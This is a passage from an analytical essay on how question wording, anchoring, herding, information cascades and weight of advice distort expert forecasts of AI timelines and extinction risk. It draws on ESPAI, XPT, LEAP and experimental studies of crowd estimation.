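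Adamczewski's remedy is to treat the two question formats as versions of one question and pool the answers. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He prefers to quote the 20% and 80% dates, because a single year doesn't show the experts' uncertainty or their disagreement. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%. One objection is that if the questions mean different things to the people answering them, 2073 isn't a forecast of any one event. Adamczewski replies that earlier analyses already merge the two formats without objection, and that readers given two headline dates will pick the one they like. He also concedes that a purist might deny that the range shows disagreement at all, since experts whose answers depend this much on wording may not have a settled opinion to disagree about.

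### Every task and every occupation

The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is the largest framing effect in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), if it is a framing effect. It also appears in the raw answers. Under the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years and a 50% chance of FAOL in 70. The contrast with the HLMI forecast is greater when the question format also differs. Under the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years.

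On a plain reading, FAOL should not come later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. Yet Grace and colleagues have found in every survey they have run that respondents put FAOL later, which they call surprising. The fourth survey, the subject of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024, but its results came out in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the forecast for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the forecast for FAOL to 2098, and the survey team still could not explain the gap.

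| Survey | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap | Years from survey to each date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 38 and 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 24 and 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 18 and 74 |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has nearly halved in two years, but FAOL has stayed about four times as far away as HLMI. This is weak evidence against explanations in which people add a fixed delay, such as fifty years for businesses to adopt the machines. However, there are only three surveys, and the FAOL dates come from curves that extend well beyond the 50 years covered by the fixed-years questions.

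Grace and colleagues list several possible causes, including that respondents may have read FAOL as a forecast of adoption, even though the question tells them to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mistakenly describes the FAOL estimate as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability. Researchers working through a long questionnaire could have misread the question in the same way.

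The two wordings may also have led respondents to picture different machines. "Occupations" may bring to mind nurses and electricians, who work with their hands, while "tasks" may suggest things a computer does on a screen. The survey offers some evidence against this explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). If they had thought automation depended on better robots, they would presumably have named manual trades more often.

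A third difference is that only the HLMI questions include an instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption. Someone who fears a great war or a collapse of research could therefore give a later date for FAOL even if they believe the milestones are the same. That would explain some of the gap, but people would have to expect a great deal of disruption for it to explain all 69 years.

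The order of the questions seems a better explanation. People who got the FAOL question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would take a long time to automate. When they reached "all occupations", they already had that job in mind and perhaps a date for it, much as people in anchoring experiments start from numbers they have produced themselves. People who got the HLMI question had not gone through these steps, and may have judged "every task" by thinking of a fairly typical task.

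Another result from 2023 supports the second half of this explanation. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 separate tasks, and the aggregate forecast for solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years. The forecast for HLMI, which requires machines to outdo people at every task, was 24 years. The three-year difference means little by itself, because different people answered the two questions and each task had only about 250 estimates, but the HLMI forecast should have been clearly later than the forecast for one of the hardest tasks. This looks like the error Tversky and Kahneman described, in which people overestimate the chance that many things will all happen.

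If that is right, the HLMI date is too early relative to the respondents' own views about hard tasks. But the FAOL date may be too late, since people who have just thought about the job they consider hardest to automate may overestimate how long automating it will take. One test would be to ask some people about FAOL without first asking about occupations, and others about HLMI after they have named the hardest task they can think of.

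### Percentages, odds and the chance of extinction

Forecasts of very unlikely or extreme events may be even more sensitive to format. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked specialists and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance of global catastrophes. Its organisers also surveyed the public. One group gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median was 5%, or 1 in 20. Another group first saw the odds of some unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

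AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes the second version of the question, which included examples such as the chance of death by lightning, at 1 in 300,000. Such an example is an anchor, and it appears to be on the same scale as the answer. The answer format also changed from a percentage to "1 in X". A percentage box encourages whole numbers, the smallest of which above zero is 1, whereas X can be in the thousands or millions. Because the examples and the answer format both changed, comparing the two groups cannot show which change caused any difference in their forecasts.

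The result matters for ESPAI because its respondents also give percentages, and their median for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI has been 5% or 10%. A sceptic can argue that people who aren't used to small probabilities write "5%" for anything that seems unlikely but worrying, and that most of them would give a tiny figure if they saw examples of tiny probabilities. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some extent, but suggest that expertise and training in mathematics could reduce it.

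Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives several replies in the FAQ. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents give 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers also stood for a chance near zero. Grace knows of only one study that has found the effect. Even if the effect is real and common, someone still has to show that the odds version gives better answers.

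The XPT comparison shows that at least one of the two medians, and perhaps both, is badly wrong as a measure of what people believe, but it doesn't show which. Seeing the odds of rare events such as lightning strikes could correct people who had no feel for small numbers, but it could equally persuade them that extinction is about as unlikely as those events, when its likelihood is what they are being asked to estimate.

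Grace also makes a weaker argument. If examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, she reasons, those who had thought a lot about advanced AI would give lower estimates, because they would already have come across such examples. In fact, their estimates are similar or somewhat higher. But people who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so their higher estimates may have prompted the thinking.

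ESPAI varies its own wording on this subject, with much smaller effects. In 2023, one question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and a second asked for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. But it was higher, with a median of 10% against 5% and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. The second figure was also higher in the 2022 survey. A specific story seems to make a catastrophe easier to imagine and so more believable. The difference between the medians exaggerates the effect, since people favour round numbers and a median can easily jump from 5 to 10.

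A third wording asked respondents to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad", with extinction as the example, was 9%. For anyone who regards permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, that category is at least as broad as the one in the direct questions. Respondents were also told to assume that HLMI would exist, which should have raised the mean if anything. Having to assign some of the 100% to good outcomes probably lowered it. Still, the medians for all these versions were between 5% and 10%, and Grace is right that the survey's basic finding (that the typical respondent doesn't regard the risk as negligible) holds for every wording used in ESPAI. None of these wordings included a list of rare events or asked for odds.

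Some wording changes make almost no difference. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, they gave some respondents a definition of the field with one extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. The answers were practically the same. Presumably, respondents already had a view on that question, whereas many had to make up a number on the spot when asked how likely extinction was.

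### Scenarios and baselines in the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts and other forecasters. One LEAP question describes three possible courses of AI progress, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. A 2025 dispute over this question involved two separate complaints.

The first criticism was that the slow scenario anchors the answers. It describes the least progress of the three, so people who expect even less have no scenario that fits their view, and everyone else may infer from the label how much progress counts as slow. Respondents may also take the moderate scenario as the most likely, assuming that the three were written around a sensible middle. This is the hint explanation of anchoring, applied to descriptions instead of numbers. The criticism is plausible, but answers to a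 single version of the question cannot confirm it. To test it, researchers would have to show some panel members a slow scenario with less progress, or add a fourth scenario below it.

The second complaint was that people had treated the results as probabilities of the scenarios, when panel members had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for what happened. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and an 80% chance that nobody will. On average, she expects 20% of the votes to go to "rapid". Another is certain that a fifth of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate". She also predicts 20%, but she sees no chance that "rapid" will win the most votes. Nobody can turn an average of such predictions into a probability without knowing how divided each forecaster expected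 the panel to be.

The institute responded to the criticism by correcting its description of the vote shares and promising to test the framing. The correction resolved the second complaint, because the forecasts had been sound answers to a different question. The first complaint requires the tests, because if the slow scenario did shift people's answers, describing those answers differently can't reverse the shift.

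LEAP's spring 2026 survey asked how high AI models' 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. This measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task at which METR estimates that a model succeeds 80% of the time, with length measured by how long skilled people need for the task. The question stated a baseline of 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. A model reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

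The forecasters expected the baseline to double or slightly more by the end of the year, and it had already doubled. The 1.5-hour figure may have pulled their forecasts down. It was the only number that every respondent saw, and it was on the same scale as the answer. Anchors of that kind have the strongest effects in experiments. But the figure was also a real measurement. Someone who knows little about METR's results should start from the latest figure she has, and if that figure is out of date, her forecast will be too low even if she reasons well from it.

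No test shows that the baseline caused the low forecasts, since that would require a comparison with people who saw a newer figure or none. Forecasters may have expected slower progress anyway, as they did elsewhere. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly every group except the leaders of AI companies had expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaving the baseline out could also have made the forecasts worse, because people who don't follow METR's work would have had to guess the measure's current value before forecasting its future one.

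## What happens when forecasters see each other's estimates

Once forecasters can see each other's answers, one person's mistake can spread to the rest. Economists call it herding when people move their stated forecasts towards those of others, whether out of deference, because they infer that the others know something, or to protect their reputations. Two simple models show how a group can lose information this way, one in which people revise their answers together and one in which they speak in turn.

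### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of joint revision in 1974. Everyone states an estimate, sees the others' estimates, and then replaces her own with a weighted average:

**new estimate of person *i* = *w*₁ × estimate of person 1 + *w*₂ × estimate of person 2 + … + *w*ₙ × estimate of person *n***

Person *i* chooses her own weights, which add up to 1, and a weight of zero means that she ignores someone. The group then repeats the step with the same weights. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) explain in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* that, under broad conditions, the group will converge on a weighted average of its first estimates. A person counts for more in that average if others give her estimates a lot of weight, and for more still if those others are influential themselves.

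The five forecasters first said 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 years, when the truth was 10. If they all count equally, they converge on their mean of 12. But if the one who said 20 is a well-known engineer, the other four might give half their weight in each round to her estimate and half to their own, while she gives 80% to her own and 5% to each of theirs. Her first answer then ends up counting ten times as much as anyone else's, and the group settles on 17.1 years. If the engineer had been the one who said 8, the same weights would have led to 9.4. Everyone would have agreed at the end in both cases, but the group would have missed by about half a year instead of seven years.

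Stubborn people also have more influence. If each person moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the group's mean in every round, their influence is inversely proportional to that fraction. Someone who moves 10% of the way has five times the influence of someone who moves 50%. This helps the group if the stubborn people are usually the accurate ones and harms it otherwise.

### Information cascades

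In an information cascade, people choose in turn, and the later ones ignore their own evidence because the earlier choices outweigh it. Banerjee described the idea in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in a separate paper.

Suppose the members of a panel vote in turn on whether a technology will work by a certain date, and both answers seem equally likely at first. Each member has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three, and hears the earlier votes but not the evidence behind them. The first member votes with her evidence. If the second member's evidence agrees with her vote, he votes the same way. If it disagrees, he has one piece of evidence on each side, and we assume he follows his own.

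The first two votes therefore reveal the first two pieces of evidence. If they conflict, they cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. But if both votes are "yes", the third person should vote "yes" even if her own evidence points to "no", because she has two pieces of evidence against one. The others then learn nothing from her vote. The fourth person knows no more than she did, so he votes "yes" too, and so does everyone after him.

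Both members of a pair are right with probability 4/9 and wrong with probability 1/9, and they split with probability 4/9. A split only postpones the outcome, so the chance that the panel settles on the wrong answer is:

**(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5**

If 25 people each voted on their own evidence alone, the majority would be wrong only about 4% of the time. In a cascade, nearly all of that evidence goes unused. The cascade has a 91% chance of starting by the sixth vote, and adding more people after that doesn't make the group more accurate. An outsider who sees 25 identical votes may feel almost certain that they are right, but the votes justify only 80% confidence.

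Nobody on this panel has reasoned badly. The third person is more likely to be right if she goes along with the first two. Voting on her own evidence would help everyone after her but make her own answer less accurate.

A cascade is also easy to break. If one more public piece of evidence of the same quality points to "no", the odds in favour of "yes" fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next person whose private evidence points to "no" then faces even odds and follows their own evidence. A consensus that has lasted for years can therefore collapse after fairly minor news, because it was based on little evidence.

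The loss also depends on the panel having to vote "yes" or "no". If members stated probabilities, the first would say 67% or 33%. After hearing 67%, the second would say 80% if his evidence agreed and 50% if it didn't. The third could then work out exactly what both had seen, so no cascade would start. This is a good reason to ask forecasters for probabilities, but the method works only if listeners realise that the 80% already includes the evidence behind the 67%. If they treat the two figures as separate evidence, they count the first member's evidence twice.

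### Three effects in Zurich

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the most cited experiment on exchanging estimates. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle, and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between answers, the students saw the group's mean for two questions, everyone's answers for two others, and nothing for the remaining two.

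Most answers were low and a few were enormous, so the ordinary mean was a poor summary. When people estimated the population density of Switzerland, the mean of their first answers was 2,644 people per square kilometre, while the true figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers and so gives much less weight to huge ones. The geometric mean for this question was 132.

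When the students in the study saw other people's answers, their estimates became much less diverse, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and sometimes outside it. It took about one more estimate on each side of the middle to enclose the true value. The students also became more confident, although the group had not become more accurate.

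The word "undermine" in the title overstates the data on accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues report in a footnote that the group's error fell slightly when students could see others' answers. Some later papers misreport this, including *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012), which describes the group as having moved away from the truth. The error identity implies that if diversity falls and the group's error doesn't rise, members must have become more accurate on average. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, cites a reanalysis by Farrell that confirms this, and argues from simulations that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's accuracy.

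So a client who used only the group's average was no worse off in this experiment, but one who judged how wrong the group might be from the spread of its answers or its members' confidence would have been misled. Clients commonly make that kind of judgment with technology forecasts, since a range of dates is often more useful than a single one.

### Experiments in which exchange helped

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people. They showed groups of 40 an image and asked, for instance, how many sweets were in a jar. Participants answered alone, then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In some groups everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest.

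In the groups with equal connections, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43%, while the average individual error fell by 23% and the error of the group's mean by 10%. People in a control group, who revised twice without seeing anyone else's answers, improved by only 3%, and their mean did not improve.

The mean seems to have improved because people whose first answers were more accurate revised them less, which gave them more influence. In DeGroot's model, equal influence would have left the mean unchanged. Becker found that more accurate people revised less even after allowing for how far each person had started from their neighbours' average. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* found the same pattern in the Zurich data.

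The groups with one central person did not reliably improve. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that person's first answer was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side.

A later experiment raises doubts about whether the benefit is dependable. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát recruited 4,000 people, and in half of the groups members exchanged only numbers. The mean improved in 45 of 100 such groups, which is no better than chance. As before, groups tended to improve when their more accurate members revised less than the others, and to get worse when those members revised more. Organisers can't assume that stubborn forecasters are right, because people forecasting distant technologies get so little feedback that their confidence may have little to do with their accuracy.

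Discussion may improve group estimates more than exchanging numbers does. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people in an auditorium eight questions, including the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, and then groups of five discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. When people answered again without having discussed a question, the crowd improved by less than 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the result.

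Answers within each group moved closer together, as in Zurich, but the groups' answers moved further apart. Errors could therefore still cancel out between groups, which would not have been possible if all 5,180 people had held a single debate. Averaging the revised answers of five people from five different groups was also more accurate than averaging everyone's first answers.

The groups did more than average their numbers. Their answers were more accurate than those from any of seven simple rules that Navajas and colleagues tried, such as taking the median or weighting people by confidence. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants gave the highest rating (7.7 out of 10) to the statement that they had shared arguments and reasoned together. These ratings would not be convincing alone, because people like to think they reason this way, but they are consistent with the lower accuracy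 of the simple rules. A minute's debate may not help as much with a forecast. People who don't know the height of the Eiffel Tower can estimate it from things they do know, but a group discussing a future invention may lack the relevant facts.

The Good Judgment Project competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. It randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to work in online teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) found that the teams forecast more accurately. Team members could share information and discuss their reasons, but they may also have worked harder because teammates were watching, and the comparison can't separate these effects. Most of the questions resolved within months, so the teams could learn whose arguments to trust.

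### What decides whether exchange helps

The effect of sharing estimates depends on how the initial estimates are distributed and which figure the organiser shows people. Suppose five forecasters predict that a new technology will arrive in 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 years. Long-range forecasts often have this shape, with a few very late dates. The organiser shows them one number, and everyone moves halfway towards it.

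| Number shown | Answers afterwards (years) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 | 20 | 31 |
| The mean, 31 | 18, 20.5, 25.5, 35.5, 55.5 | 25.5 | 31 |
| The median, 20 | 12.5, 15, 20, 30, 50 | 20 | 25.5 |

Showing forecasters the mean makes their median later, and showing them the median makes their mean earlier, even though they have learned nothing new about the technology. If a panel reports its median, seeing the mean will make its forecast more accurate if the truth is 30 years and less accurate if it is 15. This effect probably explains the slight improvement in Zurich. The students' geometric mean was too low on every question, and they saw the ordinary mean, which was much higher and pulled their estimates up towards the truth.

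Mavrodiev and colleagues built a model in which each person is pulled towards both the group's average and her own first opinion. They conclude that the effect of social influence depends on how accurate and how diverse the group was to begin with, so it makes no sense to ask whether such influence is good or bad in general.

In a discussion, a few people usually have most of the influence, and they pull the group's mean estimate towards their own view. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát argue that if these people are no more accurate than anyone else, the chance that they pull the mean in the right direction equals the share of people whose first answers lie on the same side of it as the truth. Discussion improved the mean in 69% of groups when that share was above half, and in 40% when it was below half. An analysis of earlier experiments gave similar figures, 66% and 36%. Groups that exchanged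 only numbers showed no clear difference of this kind.

They also counted chat messages. A group was more likely to improve if its most talkative member had started on the correct side of the mean, so talkative people seem to lead discussions. But how much people wrote was almost uncorrelated with how accurate they were. Each group consisted of 20 strangers who had three minutes to chat. Influence may be even more concentrated in a real committee, where members know each other's rank.

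In the example above, three of the five first answers are below the mean of 31 years, so a discussion led by a random member will probably lower the mean. That makes the mean more accurate if the technology arrives in 15 years and less accurate if it takes 50. Nobody can calculate in advance what share of first answers is on the correct side of the mean, because that requires knowing when the technology will arrive.

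Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that concentrated influence reduced the error of the mean when a few very high answers stretched the distribution, and increased it when the answers followed a bell curve. An organiser can see how skewed the first answers are. The finding qualifies Centola's view, in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022), that the concentration of influence is the key network property for a crowd's accuracy. Concentrated influence may help with skewed answers because a few absurd ones can ruin a mean, and a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have given one of them. A median also removes the effect of absurd answers, without requiring the panel to follow anyone, so part of the apparent benefit of influential people may come from comparing them with the mean, which is a poor way to average skewed answers.

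### Earnings forecasts on Estimize

In most of these experiments, people answered alone before they saw other people's answers, but on many websites they see those answers first. Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' earnings, used to work this way. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang tracked how much public information its users viewed before forecasting. Those who viewed more put less weight on their own knowledge. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the consensus was less so because some of their private knowledge never entered it. The data cover 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings announcements, according to WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019).

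When the five forecasters all adopted an expert's estimate of 13 years, the typical member likewise became more accurate while the group became less accurate. A large crowd can lose more accuracy this way. Suppose 100 users have independent errors of about 2 cents per share, and all move halfway towards one early forecast whose error is just as large and independent of theirs. Each user's typical error falls to 1.4 cents, but the consensus error rises from 0.2 cents to 1 cent. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that if everyone after the first person discards her own information, the consensus is no more accurate than the first forecast.

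Users who look up more information may differ from those who don't, so tracking them can't establish cause and effect. Da and Huang therefore persuaded Estimize to run experiments. For randomly chosen stocks and users, the site restricted what people could see before they forecast. The independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus. WashU reports that herding did the most damage when influential users forecast early. In autumn 2015, Estimize began hiding other people's estimates from users until they had posted their own.

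This is the strongest evidence that seeing forecasts can harm a group, because professionals and amateurs made real forecasts and were randomly assigned what they saw. The result is consistent with an experiment by Simoiu and colleagues, who asked nearly 2,000 people up to 1,000 quiz and prediction questions. Some people saw the crowd's current answer before giving their own. For numerical questions, this was the running median. The crowd that saw this information did worse than the crowd that didn't see it.

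These results conflict less than they seem to with the gains in Becker's and Navajas's experiments. In those experiments, everyone had to form an opinion before seeing anyone else's, so each person had her own estimate to contribute. On Estimize, a user could start from the consensus and never work out what she would have said without it. The order probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the tasks and incentives differed too. But asking for a private answer first takes little effort, and it leaves the organiser with independent answers to use if the exchange makes the estimates worse.

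### When the first speakers have gone

An inaccurate early estimate can also keep influencing a group after the people who introduced it have left. Jacobs and Campbell (1961, *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture*) seated small groups in a dark room and asked how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary, but in darkness people see it drift. People judging alone said about 4 inches. The experimenters planted assistants who said about 15 inches, then replaced the members of the group one at a time with newcomers who didn't know about the plan.

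The newcomers also gave inflated estimates and passed them on to later newcomers. The effect lasted for four or five replacements after the last assistant had left, then faded as people's own impressions gradually lowered the estimates. An expert panel that replaces a few members each year could preserve an old estimate in the same way. The estimate would presumably fade more slowly if newcomers had no impression of their own to compare it with.

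### Reputation and standing out

Unlike the people in these experiments, professional forecasters may have a reason to say something they don't believe, because their audience judges them as well as their forecasts. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) show how this can make people follow each other against their own evidence. Their argument depends on the idea that able forecasters tend to agree because they see the same truth, while poor forecasters make unrelated mistakes, so agreement looks like a sign of ability.

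Suppose half of all forecasters are able and see identical evidence, and the other half guess "yes" or "no" at random. The first speaker says "yes". If the second agrees, an audience that assumes both are reporting honestly should put the chance that the second speaker is able at 60%. If she disagrees, the chance falls to 33%. A forecaster who cares about her reputation is therefore tempted to say "yes" whatever her evidence. She also shares the blame if both are wrong. The temptation is probably greater when the outcome is 25 years away, because the audience has little besides agreement to judge her by.

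A contest can instead push forecasts apart. Suppose 99 people have said 20 years, and the closest forecast wins a prize. If the hundredth forecaster also says 20, she would have to share the prize. If she says 15, she wins all of it if the technology arrives in less than 17.5 years, so she may say 15 even if she believes 20. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses both incentives. Forecasters who want to seem well informed are tempted to move towards what everyone already expects, while those in a winner-take-all contest exaggerate their differences.

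Exaggeration of this kind makes individual forecasts worse, but it may do the average little harm if people exaggerate in both directions. Herding to protect a reputation removes the differences between forecasts that make averaging useful. Online forecasting platforms encourage both behaviours. According to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), most forecasters on these platforms mainly want the prestige of winning competitions and of having a record of accurate predictions. A bold forecast improves the chance of winning a single competition, but staying close to the crowd is a safer way to maintain a good long-term record.

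### Hiding the community forecast

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that keeps score for thousands of forecasters (*Metaculus FAQ*), hides the community forecast for a period after a question opens, so early forecasters have to think for themselves. Once the period ends, newcomers can see the community forecast before making their own, whereas Estimize's rule protects every user's first forecast from this influence, however late they make it.

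Hiding the community forecast for a period also reduces, but doesn't remove, the advantage of copying it. The community forecast is usually good, so someone who always copied it would get a high score on Metaculus without contributing anything.

Nobody seems to have tested the Metaculus rule by hiding the forecast on some questions at random and leaving it visible on others. Without such an experiment, herding is hard to detect, because forecasters who read the same news would move together anyway. The Estimize trial remains the best guide, but it concerned quarterly earnings, about which some users may know things that others don't. If forecasters of a new technology all rely on the same few public sources, they have less private knowledge to lose by herding, so hiding the forecast would probably help less.

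Hiding the consensus also has a drawback, because people who come to the site for a forecast can't see one. A platform could instead show something else, such as a few individual answers. In the experiment by Simoiu and colleagues, crowds that saw the three latest answers, or three answers from very confident people, did about as well as crowds that saw no answers. Three answers usually differ, so people may get a sense of the range without having a single number to copy.

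Automated forecasters make copying even easier. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that language models may have access to human forecasts through their training data or through search, so a model that matches the crowd may be repeating it. If a platform adds a copied forecast to its average, it counts the crowd's opinion twice. Hiding the community forecast on the platform won't prevent this if the model can find a similar forecast elsewhere.

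## How claimed expertise and confidence move a group

Panel members often know who gave an estimate. The speaker's title, confidence and fame can then affect how much the others revise their own forecasts, even if the estimate itself is the same.

Psychologists study this with a simple procedure. A person gives an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise her own. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she moves:

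**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do most office jobs by 2060. An adviser says 2035, and she changes her forecast to 2050. She moved 10 of the 25 years towards the adviser's date, so the weight she gave the advice is (2050 − 2060) / (2035 − 2060), or 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the adviser, and 1 means she adopted the adviser's date. If the adviser had also said 2060, the weight would be undefined (0/0), even though the agreement might well have made her more certain of her forecast.

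### The typical weight

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 people. On average, people gave advice a weight of 0.39, so the forecaster in the example is typical. The weight varied with how the adviser was described, but not detectably with the listeners' age, gender or culture.

| What the description suggested about the advice | Average weight | Weight corrected for publication bias | Adviser's typical error that would justify the average weight |
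|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.5 times the listener's own |
| Nothing either way | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.3 times |
| High quality | 0.48 | 0.41 | About the same |

The last column assumes bell curves and independent errors, as in the Bayesian calculation for the specialist who said 8 years. An adviser as accurate as the listener deserves a weight of 0.5, and people give roughly that weight even to someone presented as an expert. Psychologists call this underweighting of advice egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

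An adviser's title still affects a group's forecast. Suppose the five forecasters who first said 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 years hear an adviser say 20. If they give that advice a weight of 0.32, their mean rises from 12 to 14.6 years. If the same adviser has an expert's title and they give the advice a weight of 0.48, the mean rises to 15.8. The correct answer was 10 years, so the title alone adds more than a year to the group's error.

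Bailey and colleagues conclude that an adviser's perceived accuracy independently predicts how much weight people give to the advice, while real accuracy doesn't. The evidence for the second claim is weak. They could code real accuracy for only 35% of the results, so they left it out of the combined analysis. When they tested it alone, it did predict the weight.

Advice may influence forecasts more than quiz answers. When the adviser was described neutrally, people gave advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with one correct answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as sales forecasts and ratings of doctors. The second category mixes predictions with opinions, so 0.55 is only a rough guide to how much weight people would give advice about an AI timeline.

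The averages also obscure differences between individuals. Many people don't compromise at all, and either keep their own number or adopt the adviser's. A panel of ten with an average weight of 0.4 might consist of four people who adopted the adviser's number and six who kept their own.

### Advice from far away

In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), people gave less weight to advice that was further from their own opinion. Those who knew more about the subject also gave advice less weight. Taking advice made estimates more accurate, though people didn't use it as well as they could have.

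*Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is from their initial opinion?* (Ravazzolo and Røisland, 2010) shows that discounting distant advice can be rational for a listener who knows her own competence better than the adviser's, even if it looks stubborn. Suppose a forecaster expects a technology in 20 years, with a standard deviation of 10 years. She thinks the adviser is equally likely to be as good as she is or to know very little, with errors that have a standard deviation of 40 years. If the adviser says 25 years, the chance that the adviser is as good as she is rises to 73%, and the right weight on the adviser's estimate is 0.38. If the adviser says 60 years, that chance falls to 8%, and the right weight is 0.09.

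She shifts her forecast by 1.9 years in the first case and 3.7 in the second, so an extreme forecast can move a listener further even though she trusts it much less. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze et al., 2015) also concludes that the relationship between distance and the use of advice is more complex than earlier research assumed.

A strong disagreement can become permanent when each side treats the distance between their views as a sign that the other is incompetent. Neither side then learns from the other, even if both have useful evidence.

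### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Listeners rarely know how large an adviser's errors are, so they look for signs of accuracy, and confidence is the easiest to see. In *Trust, Confidence, and Expertise in a Judge-Advisor System* (2001), Sniezek and Van Swol found that people trusted confident advisers more and were more likely to follow them. This is partly reasonable, since someone who drives a road every day gives directions with less hesitation than a visitor. An adviser who is often confident and often wrong should also lose influence, provided listeners find out about the errors.

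The audience for a 25-year forecast may never find out whether it was right, and then nothing stops an adviser from overstating her confidence. In the earlier Bayesian example, the specialist's errors had a standard deviation of 20 years, which justified a weight of only 0.2. If the specialist falsely claims a standard deviation of 5 years and the forecaster believes it, the same formula gives a weight of 0.8, four times as large, and the forecaster lowers her estimate from 20 years to 10.4 instead of 17.6.

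Research on advice finds little or no relationship between how confident advisers sound and how accurate they are. Advisers also have reasons to exaggerate their confidence. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore had people compete to sell their guesses about the weights of strangers in photographs, and the competition made the sellers more overconfident.

People who get no feedback on whether advice was right can still judge an adviser by how often she agrees with the opinions they feel surest about. In experiments with simple visual judgements, this worked well as long as the adviser's errors were independent of the listener's. It fails when their errors are correlated, because the listener then mistakes shared errors for competence. Two people who learn about AI from the same few newsletters will probably each find the other well informed.

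### Fame and self-rated expertise

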